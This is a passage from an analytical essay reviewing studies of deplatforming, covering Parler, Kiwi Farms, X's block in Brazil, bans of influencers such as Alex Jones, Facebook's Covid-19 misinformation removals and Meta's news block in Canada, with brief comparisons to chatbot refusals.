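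*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that the forum's posts, active users and web traffic all ended up at about half their earlier level. During the outages, members moved to the forum's own Telegram channels, where they sometimes wrote more than they had on the forum, and they returned once it reopened. Activity at Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival, did not rise significantly.

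Vu and colleagues report that 87% of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members. The first figure probably exaggerates the effect because it covers everyone who had posted only occasionally since 2013, many of whom must have left years before the campaign. The difference between the groups still fits what happened at Parler, where the heaviest users were the most likely to find another platform. The publicity also brought in nearly 1,500 new members, whose posts were unusually toxic for the first few weeks.

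### Why close substitutes matter

The availability of close substitutes explains much of the difference between Twitter and Parler. People who followed a suspended Twitter account could still find most of the same people and news on Twitter. Looking for the account on another site took effort, and most of its audience didn't try. Parler's users lost the whole service, but they could easily switch to several other sites with equally loose rules.

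Parler had grown as a substitute for Twitter. Chellappa, Gomez and Zhang (2025), in *Multihoming on Social Media Platforms*, describe it as working much like Twitter except that it promised not to remove legal posts. They searched Twitter for the usernames of all 13.27 million people who ever joined Parler, an imperfect way to match accounts, and found 45.9% of them. Of those, 92% had joined Twitter first. Parler sign-ups rose from about 1,000 a day to nearly 11,000 in the three weeks after Twitter first labelled one of Trump's posts as misinformation in May 2020. Twitter had not removed the post, and many people who joined Parler kept their Twitter accounts.

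Parler's users moved to Rumble, a video site, and Telegram, a messaging app, so loose rules and like-minded company seem to have mattered more to them than format. Nearly half already had an account on Twitter, which worked much like Parler, yet the Nielsen data show no significant rise in their use of mainstream social media. However, a measure of daily visits could not have picked up an increase among people who already used a mainstream site such as YouTube every day, as many may have. Kiwi Farms members also seem to have put community ahead of format, since they passed over a rival forum with similar interests and followed their own community to a messaging app.

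In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2025) found through an experiment that ordinary users are also hard to predict. Participants agreed to install software that blocked Instagram or YouTube on their phones. They switched to several kinds of app and spent much more time away from screens. A list of similar products would have missed many of these replacements.

Brazil's Supreme Court later blocked a large, mainstream platform, X (formerly Twitter), on 30 August 2024 after the company refused to comply with court orders. The block lasted 39 days. Meyer (2024) reported in *Millions of new users flock to Bluesky* that Bluesky, a close copy of Twitter, gained 2 million sign-ups within about a week. That was equivalent to 5% to 10% of X's Brazilian users, depending on the estimate. Some people got round the block, and FGV Comunicação Rio, in *Após queda no volume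 de postagens, debate político no X*, counted an average of 82,000 people still posting each day.

These holdouts leaned right. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tracked 7,471 politically engaged users and found that right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active during the block as left-leaning ones, after adjusting for how much each had posted in June. The court had clashed with the right over false claims about the 2022 election, and ignoring the block was a way to show loyalty. Three months after the block ended, news shared on X in Brazil was still more conservative than before, and 9% of the users had not returned.

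Most of them returned, and political debate on X went back to its earlier volume. Parler was offline for only about a week longer, but according to The Regulatory Review it never regained its former audience. When a large platform reopens, most of its users' contacts are still there. By the time Parler reopened, its most committed users had settled elsewhere, and the rest had less reason to go back.

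## Whether audiences followed banned influencers and hate organisations

People who follow a banned account lose only one source among many, unlike the banned Twitter users who moved to Gettr. The followers are closer to chatbot users who get a refusal, since both can either look for the missing material or read something else.

In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, a study from 2024, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues measured public interest in influencers before and after bans. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) examined what people saw and posted on Facebook after the company removed the leaders of hate organisations they followed.

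### Measuring attention across the whole web

A count of views on one platform can't show whether an audience has shrunk or moved elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted Google searches for each influencer and views of their Wikipedia page, which should reflect public interest wherever the influencer now posts.

To find bans, the researchers searched the titles of Reddit posts for phrases such as "was banned from", then looked for a reliable source to confirm each one. They left out organisations, as well as people with too few searches for Google's figures to be dependable. The final set contained 165 bans of 101 people between 2016 and 2021, all by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. These people included Alex Jones, who runs the conspiracy-theory site Infowars, and the British commentator Katie Hopkins. The platforms imposed 116 of the bans for hate, harassment or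 incitement to violence, and 23 for misinformation or manipulation of the platform. Since Reddit's users are mostly Western and English-speaking, the results may not hold for influencers elsewhere.

The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare banned influencers with people whom platforms banned later. These people resemble the banned influencers more closely than ordinary celebrities would. But people heading for a ban may be growing more famous, which would make the banned group's decline look larger than it was. However, attention to the two groups followed similar trends until the month before the ban.

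### How far attention fell

After twelve months, both measures were well below the level that the comparison group implied.

| Measure | Estimated change after 12 months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches | −63% | −75% to −46% |
| Wikipedia page views | −43% | −57% to −24% |

An influencer who would otherwise have had 1,000 searches a month would have had about 370.

Bans usually follow a controversy, which can also affect attention. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a controversy is only likely to increase attention, so the true effect of the ban must be at least as large as their estimate. But a controversy may sometimes reduce attention, because a scandal can end a career. Milo Yiannopoulos, a far-right commentator whom Twitter banned in 2016, later lost his job at the news site Breitbart over remarks about sex between adults and teenage boys. Losing that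 job could have reduced interest in him even if he had kept his Twitter account.

Attention fell most steeply for the best-known people. A year before their bans, the top third averaged about 13,000 Wikipedia views a day and the rest about 100. Searches for the top third fell by a further 59% on top of the decline for the rest. Searches for people banned for misinformation or manipulation also fell by an extra 60% compared with searches for people banned for other reasons. This result is the most relevant to the reliability of information, but it comes from only 23 bans, and the interval runs from 8% to 82%.

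Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and suggest that platforms consider temporary ones. But their data can't establish that the two work equally well, because the interval for searches after a temporary ban runs from 46% lower to 135% higher than after a permanent one. In the version published in 2025, they add that bans from several platforms reduced attention further.

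### Whether a ban advertises its target

Critics of bans often cite the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an online photograph of her mansion made the photograph famous.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that attention jumped in the month before the ban, probably because of the controversy that led to it, and was still high in the month of the ban. It then fell steadily relative to the comparison group.

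Daily figures for Infowars show that such a spike can be short. On 6 August 2018, Facebook and YouTube removed Alex Jones's main pages, and three days later he told his audience, "The more I'm persecuted, the stronger I get." Jack Nicas tested that claim for the New York Times in an article that Pulse Uganda republished as *Alex Jones said bans would strengthen him; he was wrong*. Visits to the Infowars website rose by 67% in the first two weeks, to about 777,000 a day, but were almost back to their earlier level within about a month.

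Even at its height, the surge did not make up for the loss. The website had gained roughly 310,000 visits a day, while the removed Facebook and YouTube channels had been getting about 900,000 video views a day. Counting visits and views, Jones's daily audience fell from nearly 1.4 million in the three weeks before the bans to about 715,000 in the three weeks after. These totals leave out his Twitter videos and the Infowars app, though Nicas found signs that both were smaller than the channels Jones had lost.

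Twitter banned Jones a month later. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) looked for a Streisand effect after the bans of Jones, Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*. They compared tweets from the six months before each ban with those from the six months after. Posts about the three men surged just before the bans and died down quickly afterwards. On average, the number of posts about them fell by 92%, and the number of people mentioning them for the first time, which should have risen if the bans had drawn new people's attention to them, fell by 90%.

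Some of this fall was automatic, because nobody could reply to the banned accounts any more and opponents stopped calling for bans that had already happened. Tweets that tagged Jones's account dropped from about 520 a day to 3. Jhaver and colleagues also compared each man with a similar person or outlet that was not banned, such as the news site Drudge Report for Jones. The estimated falls in this comparison were smaller but still large, at 64% for Jones, 81% for Yiannopoulos and 79% for Benjamin.

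Downloads of the Infowars app rose sixfold to 25,500 a day in the two weeks after the August bans. The surge was brief, but some of those users may have kept the app long after the publicity ended.

### How many viewers replacement sites won back

Many far-right video makers already had a second channel on the fringe video site BitChute. Klinenberg (2022), in *Does Deplatforming Work?*, studied 79 of them, using the different dates on which YouTube removed them to estimate the effect of the bans. Their BitChute views rose by 50%, but their audiences there had been so small that this replaced only 5.9% of the views they had lost on YouTube.

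The banned influencers recovered far more of their income than of their audience. Their weekly Bitcoin revenue rose by 30%, enough to replace about 65% of the income Klinenberg estimates they lost. The viewers who followed them therefore seem to have been unusually willing to pay, which suggests that these viewers were the most committed part of the audience.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser similarly found that when YouTube removed far-right channels, the channels' audiences on BitChute did not make up for the ones they had lost. They checked 11,198 YouTube channels over 22 months in 2018 and 2019 to see which ones YouTube had removed, then looked for the removed far-right channels on BitChute.

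Donald Trump, who was far more famous than any of these video makers, also lost much of his reach. According to Nieman Lab, the New York Times counted likes and shares for his social media posts before the January 2021 bans and for the statements he published afterwards on his own websites and by email. The median fell 87%, from 272,000 to 36,000. He also left the presidency during that period, so the bans may not explain the whole drop.

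### Facebook's removal of hate organisations' leaders

These figures show how large an audience remained but not what happened to the individuals in it. Thomas and Wahedi, who worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, could follow individual users. They studied six occasions when the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once.

Thomas and Wahedi counted people as part of an organisation's audience if, in the month before a removal, they had viewed more than four posts by the removed members or interacted with them directly. The researchers followed the main sample of 26,359 people for 44 days. The removal dates depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, not on how the audience was behaving. Because the dates differed, the researchers could compare, on any given day, people whose organisation had lost its leaders with people whose organisation had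 not. This comparison matters because the George Floyd protests began during the study and views of hateful content rose sharply across all the audiences.

Before the removals, people in the sample saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day, as judged by Facebook's automated hate-speech detector. Afterwards they saw about 10% fewer, a fall of nearly half a post a day. The fall remained when Thomas and Wahedi excluded everything the removed members had written, so users were not simply replacing that material with hateful posts by other people.

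The average combines different results for the core and peripheral audiences. The core audience was the quarter who had viewed the most posts by the removed members, and the peripheral audience had viewed none in the two weeks before the first removal.

| Audience | First weeks after a removal | Over the longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Saw and posted more hateful content | Saw and posted less than they would have without the removal |
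| Peripheral | Saw and posted less hateful content | Still saw and posted less |

The core audience also interacted more with fellow audience members at first, but this backlash disappeared within two months. Thomas and Wahedi extended the data to 73 days and added a comparison group of Facebook users with similar interests who had not been following the organisations. Another removal happened during the extra weeks, but results for the individual organisations mostly moved in the same direction, so that removal alone did not cause the reversal.

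Thomas and Wahedi see the backlash as a sign that the core audience had no alternative to Facebook. They reason that people who could easily reach the organisation on another platform would have become less active on Facebook straight away. That inference is weak, because an angry supporter could join the organisation's Telegram channel and complain on Facebook on the same day.

They also argue that the audience would have kept posting hateful content on Facebook if the organisations had still been influencing it from elsewhere. This is a better argument, but people may have learned to save such posts for a site that allows them. The data cover only Facebook, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Meta also has an interest in showing that its removals work, and outside researchers cannot fully check the results because the company does not share individual records.

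### What searches miss

Google and Wikipedia figures cover the whole web, but they can miss committed followers. Someone who has bookmarked a website or joined a private Telegram channel doesn't need to search for the person who runs it, so searches could fall by 63% while the core audience stayed the same size. Many of the people who do look up a banned influencer are critics, journalists or curious bystanders who never watch the videos.

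Visits to Jones's online shop show some activity that searches can miss. According to Michigan Public's *Alex Jones' defamation trials show the limits of deplatforming* (2022), traffic to the shop held steady for about a year and a half after the bans. It declined during 2020, then rose around that year's presidential election to levels last seen two years before the bans. Jones told a court that Infowars had earned around $70 million in its latest financial year, compared with an estimated $53 million in 2018.

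Megan Squire, the researcher who tracked the shop's traffic, considers Jones an exception. He already had his own video site and radio network, and his company made most of its money from products such as dietary supplements. Andrew Anglin, who founded the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer, lacked comparable resources. After he lost his web address in 2017, he had to switch to a new one 14 times and lost traffic each time.

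Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, used browsing records to follow 12,400 American Twitter users in early 2021. Immediately after Twitter banned Trump, their page views on 28 alternative sites, such as Gab and Breitbart, rose by about 6%. The increase then faded at a rate that would have erased it in roughly six weeks. Some of it may have come from the shutdown of Parler three days after Trump's ban.

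The increase in alternative social media use was concentrated among readers of strongly right-leaning news. The share of these readers using such platforms on a given day, summed across platforms, rose by 8.9 percentage points. It rose by 12.3 points among those who had read at least ten pages of such news in the first days of January. The same readers became less likely to visit alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times, so some may have replaced one fringe source with another. People who started using alternative sites generally did not cut back on Twitter. This is another reason to doubt that the backlash on Facebook shows a lack of alternatives.

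The difference between casual and committed audiences may also explain why banning influencers reduced overall attention to them, while shutting down Parler did not measurably reduce visits to fringe sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that many people come across an influencer by chance on a mainstream platform, whereas Parler's users had gone there on purpose. If so, bans work best at preventing chance encounters. A chatbot user who asks a question is also looking for something on purpose, but may care much less about finding it than a devoted fan would.

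People can also lose interest in a person without losing interest in that person's claims. Jhaver and colleagues found that after Twitter banned Jones, tweets with the hashtag #pizzagate, about a false child-abuse conspiracy, fell by 48%, but tweets about "chemtrails", the supposed poisoning of the air by aircraft, rose by 6%. Many other people promoted the chemtrails theory, so Jones's followers could easily hear it from somebody else.

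## Facebook's removal of claims about vaccines and the origin of Covid-19

Facebook had already banned individual speakers such as Alex Jones. During the pandemic, it also drew up a list of false claims about Covid-19 and vaccines and deleted posts that made them, no matter who wrote them. This resembles a chatbot's refusal to discuss a topic more closely than closing a forum does, because it limits what people can read about particular factual questions.

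### What Facebook removed

Before 2020, Facebook had never removed whole categories of false claims worldwide. It adopted a policy of doing so on 28 January 2020, according to its parent company's request for advice from the Oversight Board (Meta, 2022). During a public health emergency, Facebook would delete a claim if health authorities advised that it was false and could contribute to imminent physical harm. An early example was the claim that drinking bleach cures the coronavirus.

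On 18 November 2020, Facebook removed Stop Mandatory Vaccination, an anti-vaccine page with more than 360,000 members. On 3 December, as the first Covid-19 vaccines arrived, it announced that it would delete false claims about them, and on 8 February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. The company's running notice, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), gives examples of the claims added to the policy that day, including that vaccines cause autism, that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that Covid-19 is man-made.

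The list eventually reached about 80 claims. According to the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, the company deleted 27 million pieces of content from Facebook and Instagram between March 2020 and July 2022, and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. The rules still allowed users to ask "Do vaccines cause autism?", criticise vaccine mandates or describe a personal experience. But Facebook made some permitted posts less visible, including shocking stories about vaccines that might have been true.

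### Fewer posts, but no clear fall in engagement

Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, examined 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a page, but any member can post in a group. The researchers chose their sample on 15 November 2020, three days before Facebook removed Stop Mandatory Vaccination. By the end of February 2022, Facebook had removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups. It had also removed 12 of the 102 pro-vaccine pages and 3 of the 8 pro-vaccine groups.

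Broniatowski and colleagues used a comparative interrupted time series. They fitted a statistical model to a year of weekly figures from before the removals, projected it forward to February 2022, and measured the gap between the projected and actual figures. They then compared the gap for anti-vaccine pages and groups with the gap for pro-vaccine ones. For example, posts on anti-vaccine pages ended up at 49% of the projected level and posts on pro-vaccine pages at 72%, so posts on anti-vaccine pages fell by 32% relative to those on pro-vaccine pages (0.49 ÷ 0.72 = 0.68).

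The table shows the departures from the projections. Engagement is the total number of likes, comments, shares and other reactions.

| Measure | Anti-vaccine pages | Anti-vaccine groups | Pro-vaccine pages | Pro-vaccine groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | −51% | −68% | −28% | No significant change |
| Engagement | No significant change | +33% | −22% | No significant change |

The anti-vaccine groups had about a third as many posts as projected, but total engagement was a third higher than projected, so the average post got roughly four times as much engagement. Some of that increase probably reflects greater interest in vaccines generally, since engagement did not rise significantly more in these groups than in pro-vaccine groups.

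The 95% confidence interval for the change in engagement with anti-vaccine pages runs from a 72% fall to a 90% rise, so a large drop remains possible. The study also covered only public pages and groups, so it would have missed any activity that continued in five anti-vaccine groups after they went private.

The remaining posts did not become more accurate. On anti-vaccine pages, the odds that a post was about severe reactions to Covid-19 vaccines rose by 41%, while a smaller share of posts were about conspiracy theories. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that some readers wanted information about a new vaccine before anyone had specifically debunked many of the false claims about it. If so, deleting posts did not give those readers the information they wanted.

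People could also still find anti-vaccine material easily. Administrators linked to one another's pages and posted the same material in several groups, so a copy often survived when Facebook removed the original. Both practices became much less common after the policy began, but new groups formed and joined the network.

### Where people went instead

In anti-vaccine groups, the odds that a post linked to a low-credibility website rose by 21%. On pages, such links became more common until September 2021 and then declined, leaving no overall change. However, the odds that users engaged with posts containing these links were 2.7 times as high as projected.

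After the policy, links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab became about three times as common both on Facebook pages and in groups. YouTube and Twitter had started removing Covid-19 misinformation too, so people who wanted to share a banned video had good reason to use a site with looser rules. The increase is evidence of displacement, but it doesn't show how many people clicked the links. The before-and-after comparison also had no control group, and these sites were growing anyway.

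Mitts, Pisharody and Shapiro (2022), in *Removal of Anti-Vaccine Content Impacts Social Media Discourse*, looked for displacement from Facebook to Twitter. They followed 160 Facebook groups that discussed Covid-19 vaccines and recorded which ones Facebook removed between April and September 2021. Using difference-in-differences, they compared Twitter users who had cited a removed group with Twitter users who had cited a group that was still open.

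In the month after a removal, users who had cited the removed group used 10% to 33% more anti-vaccine keywords on Twitter than the comparison users. The Independent's *Banning anti-vax groups on Facebook only drives them to Twitter, study suggests* reports the researchers' view that these users became more committed to anti-vaccine ideas. The increase in keywords can't establish that, because someone who starts posting the same opinions on Twitter instead of Facebook will also use more of these keywords there. The study doesn't show whether the extra tweets outweighed the posts that disappeared from Facebook, or whether people who only read the groups found a replacement.

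Some discussion may also have moved to other groups within Facebook. In *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress*, Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix that anti-vaccine talk had spread from specialist groups into broader right-wing ones. A study of vaccine groups alone would miss that shift and could overstate the fall in posts.

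Facebook also directed people to better sources, much as a chatbot does when it redirects a user. By April 2020, it had pointed more than 2 billion people to health authorities, and more than 350 million of them, about one in six, had clicked through. Facebook users clicked less often on prompts explaining why a post had received a fact-checker's label. In the 90 days before 9 December 2022, an average of 3% of them did so, compared with 19% of Instagram users.

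Meta also tested general labels that linked to its Covid-19 information centre. People who saw each label at most once every 30 days were more likely to click through than people who saw them without limit, so people may learn to ignore a redirect that is repeated. Showing fewer labels, or none, did not significantly increase misinformation on the platform.

### Twitter's removals

Twitter announced on 16 December 2020 that it would remove false claims about Covid-19 vaccines. On 1 March 2021, it added a "five strikes" rule, under which repeat offenders received increasingly severe penalties and eventually lost their accounts. It stopped enforcing both policies in November 2022.

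*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets about vaccines from 6.7 million accounts. It sorted users into 25 communities by who retweeted whom, then compared each vaccine-sceptical community with a similar pro-vaccine one, using the same kind of projection as the Facebook study.

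After the removals began, the odds that a tweet in the sample came from the community of the best-known American sceptics were 67% below the projection. During the five-strikes period, they were 22% below it. But other sceptical communities grew. In the five-strikes period, the odds for a community of vaccine-sceptical doctors were almost five times as high as projected. The combined share of tweets from all the sceptical communities rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. Their tweets also spread further, going from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200, and the quality of the websites they linked to declined.

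The 60% figure is a share, so it could have risen even if sceptics tweeted no more than before. Health agencies and their supporters had less reason to tweet about vaccines once most people who wanted to be vaccinated had been, while opponents still had mandates to protest.

McCabe and colleagues found that followers of the 70,000 accounts Twitter suspended in January 2021 shared less misinformation afterwards. The 2025 study's results were more mixed. Vaccine tweets from the community that included Donald Trump fell sharply, but two related communities of right-wing influencers and commentators took up a larger share of the conversation during the five-strikes period. Both results can be true, because McCabe and colleagues followed particular users, while the 2025 study tracked whole communities for longer and only on vaccines.

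### Whether the claims would have spread further without removal

Experts told the Oversight Board that misinformation on Facebook had fallen substantially after the removals began and would rise again if the removals stopped. The experts had little access to Meta's data, but their argument is plausible. The first vaccinations came within weeks of the new rules, and false claims might have spread much faster if Facebook had left them up, so the removals could have worked even if engagement only stayed level.

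The Facebook study cannot rule this out. Its projection is based on a year in which no Covid-19 vaccine was available to the public, so it doesn't account for the surge of interest when vaccination began. Comparing with pro-vaccine pages and groups corrects for that surge if it was equally large on both sides, but not if vaccination gave opponents more to talk about than supporters. The comparison is also imperfect because Facebook removed some pro-vaccine pages too.

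The Twitter study has the same weakness. Broniatowski and colleagues consider it implausible that another event hid the policy's success, because that event would have had to happen at the right time, affect sceptics far more than supporters, and have a large and lasting effect. However, vaccine mandates seem to fit much of that description, and the timing did not have to be exact because the five-strikes period lasted almost 21 months.

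As a further check, Broniatowski and colleagues compared monthly changes in each community with Twitter's own counts of deleted posts and suspended accounts, and got largely the same results. But Twitter probably removed more in months when there was more misinformation to remove, which could make it look as if removals caused misinformation. The researchers describe their results as associations and do not claim that the policy caused the increases.

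Mitts and colleagues guard best against this problem. Their comparison users were tweeting about the same subject in the same months, so a general surge in anti-vaccine feeling would have affected both sets of users. The comparison could still mislead if Facebook removed the groups whose supporters were already becoming more active. The study also covers only Twitter, so it cannot show whether removal slowed the growth of anti-vaccine material overall.

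Vaccine hesitancy among American Facebook users fell by about half in the first months of 2021, according to a survey cited by Meta. The drop doesn't show that the removals worked, since millions of people were also watching friends and relatives get vaccinated safely.

Even perfect enforcement might have had a limited effect. Tech Policy Press' *Reviewing new science on social media misinformation and partisan assortment* describes research estimating that vaccine-sceptical posts without a fact-checker's warning lowered vaccination rates by just over 2 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points for posts that fact-checkers had flagged. Far more people saw the unflagged posts. Moderation may explain part of that gap, because Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people. But the gap also suggests that much of the damage came from posts that fact-checkers had not rated false.

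### The claim that the virus was man-made

The February 2021 list put a question about the virus's origin alongside well-studied claims about vaccines. It included the claim that Covid-19 is "man-made or manufactured", which the Associated Press (2021) described as including the claim that someone created it in a Chinese lab. Facebook's wording did not cover the separate theory that a natural virus escaped from a lab that was studying it, but a moderator could easily have confused the two.

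On 26 May 2021, Facebook announced that it would stop removing the claim that the virus was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from health experts. President Joe Biden said the same day that US intelligence agencies were examining rival theories, including a laboratory accident, according to Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man made* (2021). Nobody had shown the claim to be true during the 107 days of the ban, but Facebook could no longer treat the question as settled.

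The claim had also not met Facebook's own standard for removal. *Facebook files reveal Biden administration had Facebook censor true information*, an article in the conservative news site The Post Millennial, quotes an internal email about four claims that the company had removed, including this one. Fact-checkers had rated them false, but the company "didn't have a harm assessment" for them. According to the email, Facebook removed them because of pressure from the Biden administration and "shouldn't have done it."

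That missing assessment matters because the case for removal depends on how likely a claim is to be false and how much harm it would do. Drinking bleach is dangerous, so it makes sense to delete posts that recommend it even if moderators make some mistakes. Believing that the virus came from a lab doesn't by itself make anyone ill, although the claim can encourage hostility towards Asian people. With less harm to prevent, Facebook needed to be more certain that the claim was false, but it had less reason to be certain than it did with the claim that vaccines cause autism.

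The appeals figures don't capture this kind of mistake. A moderator who deleted a post in March 2021 for claiming the virus was man-made was applying the rule correctly, so an appeal should have failed. The error was in the list of banned claims, which individual appeals could not correct.

Facebook had no reliable way to find such errors. The Oversight Board found that Meta had not gone back to health authorities to ask whether the listed claims were still false and harmful. The public list also had no change log, so users couldn't see when the company had added or dropped a claim. Facebook took the origin claim off the list amid intense political attention, and a less prominent claim might have stayed there much longer.

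The rest of the policy changed slowly. In July 2022, Meta asked its Oversight Board whether labelling false claims or making them less visible would now be better than removing them (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). The Board advised Meta to continue removals while the World Health Organization's emergency declaration lasted, but to start reviewing each of the 80 claims. Meta ended the rules in many countries in June 2023, after the declaration had lapsed (Engadget, *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*).

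### Whether the reversal damaged trust

Banning a claim that later becomes credible could lead people to trust unreliable sources on other topics. Suppose a fringe website says Facebook is hiding the truth about the virus's origin, and Facebook then lifts its ban. Readers may decide the website was right and start to believe what it says about vaccines too. Meta's request to the Oversight Board quotes a similar warning from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, that removing false content "may undermine the scientific process and public trust".

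These are predictions. Neither Meta nor the Oversight Board reported measuring how the reversal affected trust in Facebook, health agencies or fringe sources, and the studies of Facebook and Twitter did not measure trust either. The effect would be hard to isolate now because Facebook lifted the ban everywhere at once, on the day of Biden's announcement, so anyone whose trust changed that week may have been reacting to the president. Leaving false claims up can also do harm. Experts in several regions told the Board that Covid-19 misinformation had weakened trust in scientists and health authorities.

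## Blocked news in Canada and blocked websites in China

Facebook's pandemic rules mostly removed material that was less reliable than what stayed up. In Canada, by contrast, Meta has blocked professional news on Facebook and Instagram since August 2023, and China's government blocks foreign news sites such as the BBC and the *New York Times*. Both cases resemble a chatbot declining a question it could have answered well, because people lost a source that was often better than what remained.

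### Why Meta blocks news in Canada

In June 2023, Canada passed the Online News Act, which requires large online platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations whose work they carry. It applied to only two companies, Google and Meta. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year into a fund for Canadian journalism. Meta said news had no economic value to its business, and by 9 August it had removed Canadian and foreign news from Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada. When someone posts a news link, Canadians see a box with the words "In response to Canadian government legislation, news content can't be shared", according to Reuters' *When Facebook blocks news, studies show the political risks that follow* (2024).

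Meta was still blocking news links in November 2026, as Murray (2026) reported in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*. The company told Politico that it hoped to restore news by the end of the year through trade talks between Canada and the United States. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, Heer (2026) interpreted this remark as a pressure tactic. On 2 December, the Canadian union Unifor urged the government to reject any deal that exempts Meta without fair payment to publishers (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

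### How much of their audience news outlets lost

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research project at McGill University and the University of Toronto, has tracked the block from the start. *Old News, New Reality*, which it published in August 2024, compared about three and a half weeks in May and June 2023 with the same weeks a year later. Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their likes, comments and shares on Facebook and Instagram, and 43% across the five main social media platforms. Engagement rose 24% on TikTok, fell 22% on YouTube and stayed level on X.

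The Observatory estimates that Canadians saw news posts about 11 million fewer times a day. That figure is rough because Meta doesn't publish Canadian view counts. The researchers instead multiplied the lost engagement by ratios from studies of American users: 18 views per reaction, comment or share on Facebook and 57 on Instagram.

Small outlets suffered most. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting anywhere. Lavigne, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *The News Canadians Actually See* that engagement with rural outlets fell by 89% in the six months after the block, compared with 48% for outlets in large cities. Several big owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble at the time, so Meta's block did not cause all of these losses.

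The largest broadcasters eventually recovered. Davla, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Like it or Not*, found that CBC, CTV and Global News kept their total engagement by moving to TikTok, whose share of it rose from 4.6% in January 2022 to 73.5% in July 2024. But the people who like a CBC video on TikTok may not be the people who used to see CBC on Facebook, and the move didn't help those who never used TikTok.

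### Who noticed, and what they did next

In a July 2024 survey of 1,463 Canadian adults, only 22% knew about the block. Among those who said they used Facebook or Instagram for news, about half knew. 70% of Facebook users said they still got news there. Some did see news because people posted screenshots of articles or altered web addresses to get past the filter. 36% of users remembered seeing something from a news organisation in the previous six months.

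Awareness of the news block was still low in January 2026, when Lavigne and colleagues surveyed 1,518 people. They asked whether news outlets could publish on each platform, and 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users correctly said no. Some of these users may have been guessing, since only 39% of TikTok users knew that outlets *can* publish on TikTok.

Lavigne and colleagues then asked the 605 Facebook and Instagram users who knew about the block what they had started doing since it began. People could choose several answers.

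| Response to the block | Share of users who knew about it |
|---|---|
| Visiting news websites directly | 45% |
| Using a news app | 36% |
| Following journalists directly | 19% |
| Using another social media platform | 17% |
| Sharing news by private message | 12% |
| Subscribing to newsletters or blogs | 11% |
| Listening to podcasts | 11% |
| No change | 22% |
| Disengaging from news | 5% |

The most common response among people who noticed the block was to go straight to the kind of source that Meta had removed, which is an unusually encouraging result on displacement. However, 45% of 605 people is about 270, or 18% of everyone surveyed. People who know about the block probably follow the news more closely than average, and some may have said they turned to these sources when they already used them or never started.

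The 2024 report found "no evidence of any substitution", which seems to contradict these answers, but it covered only social media. Canadians had not engaged more with politicians on Facebook and Instagram, or with news outlets on other platforms. Someone who bookmarked the CBC website would not have shown up in those data. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* criticizes the report for having no figures for news websites and apps. The survey answers help fill that gap, but visit records like the ones Nielsen collected for Parler would be more convincing.

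### What filled the gap on Facebook

If Canadians had replaced news with worse material, political discussion groups on Facebook would be a likely place to find it. Parker, Park and colleagues (2024), in *When journalism is turned off*, collected posts from 244 of these groups between June and December 2023 and checked their links against a list of known misinformation sites. The share of links to such sites fell from 2.8% before the block to 1.4% afterwards.

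The number of misinformation links posted per day also fell, from about 81 in the ten weeks before 9 August (5,612 links in total) to about 37 in the almost 21 weeks after it (5,306 links). Parker and colleagues suggest that users thought of these sites as news and stopped trying to post them. Meta's filter may also have blocked some of the links. Neither explanation means that people in the groups had become better at judging sources, and the count leaves out false claims in memes or ordinary text.

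Group members often posted screenshots instead. In a smaller sample of groups, posts with screenshots of Canadian news rose from about 19 a week to 68, while posts with links to Canadian news fell by about 192 a week. Screenshots replaced only about a quarter of the lost posts, but they attracted as many reactions in total as the links had. In *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada* (Nieman Lab, 2024), Sara Parker said that people often shared just the headline and a key paragraph, mostly from national outlets. Readers still got some accurate news, but they saw less of each story and little local news.

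Reuters reported a less reassuring figure from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of websites. Unreliable sources received 2.2% of likes, comments and shares in Canada in the 90 days before the block and 6.9% in the 90 days after it. Their share would have risen even if nobody had engaged more with unreliable sites. A 70% fall in engagement with all other sources would be enough on its own to raise it from 2.2% to 6.9%. Parker and colleagues found that Facebook engagement fell by 64% for national outlets and 85% for local ones, so the disappearance of reliable news could explain the whole increase.

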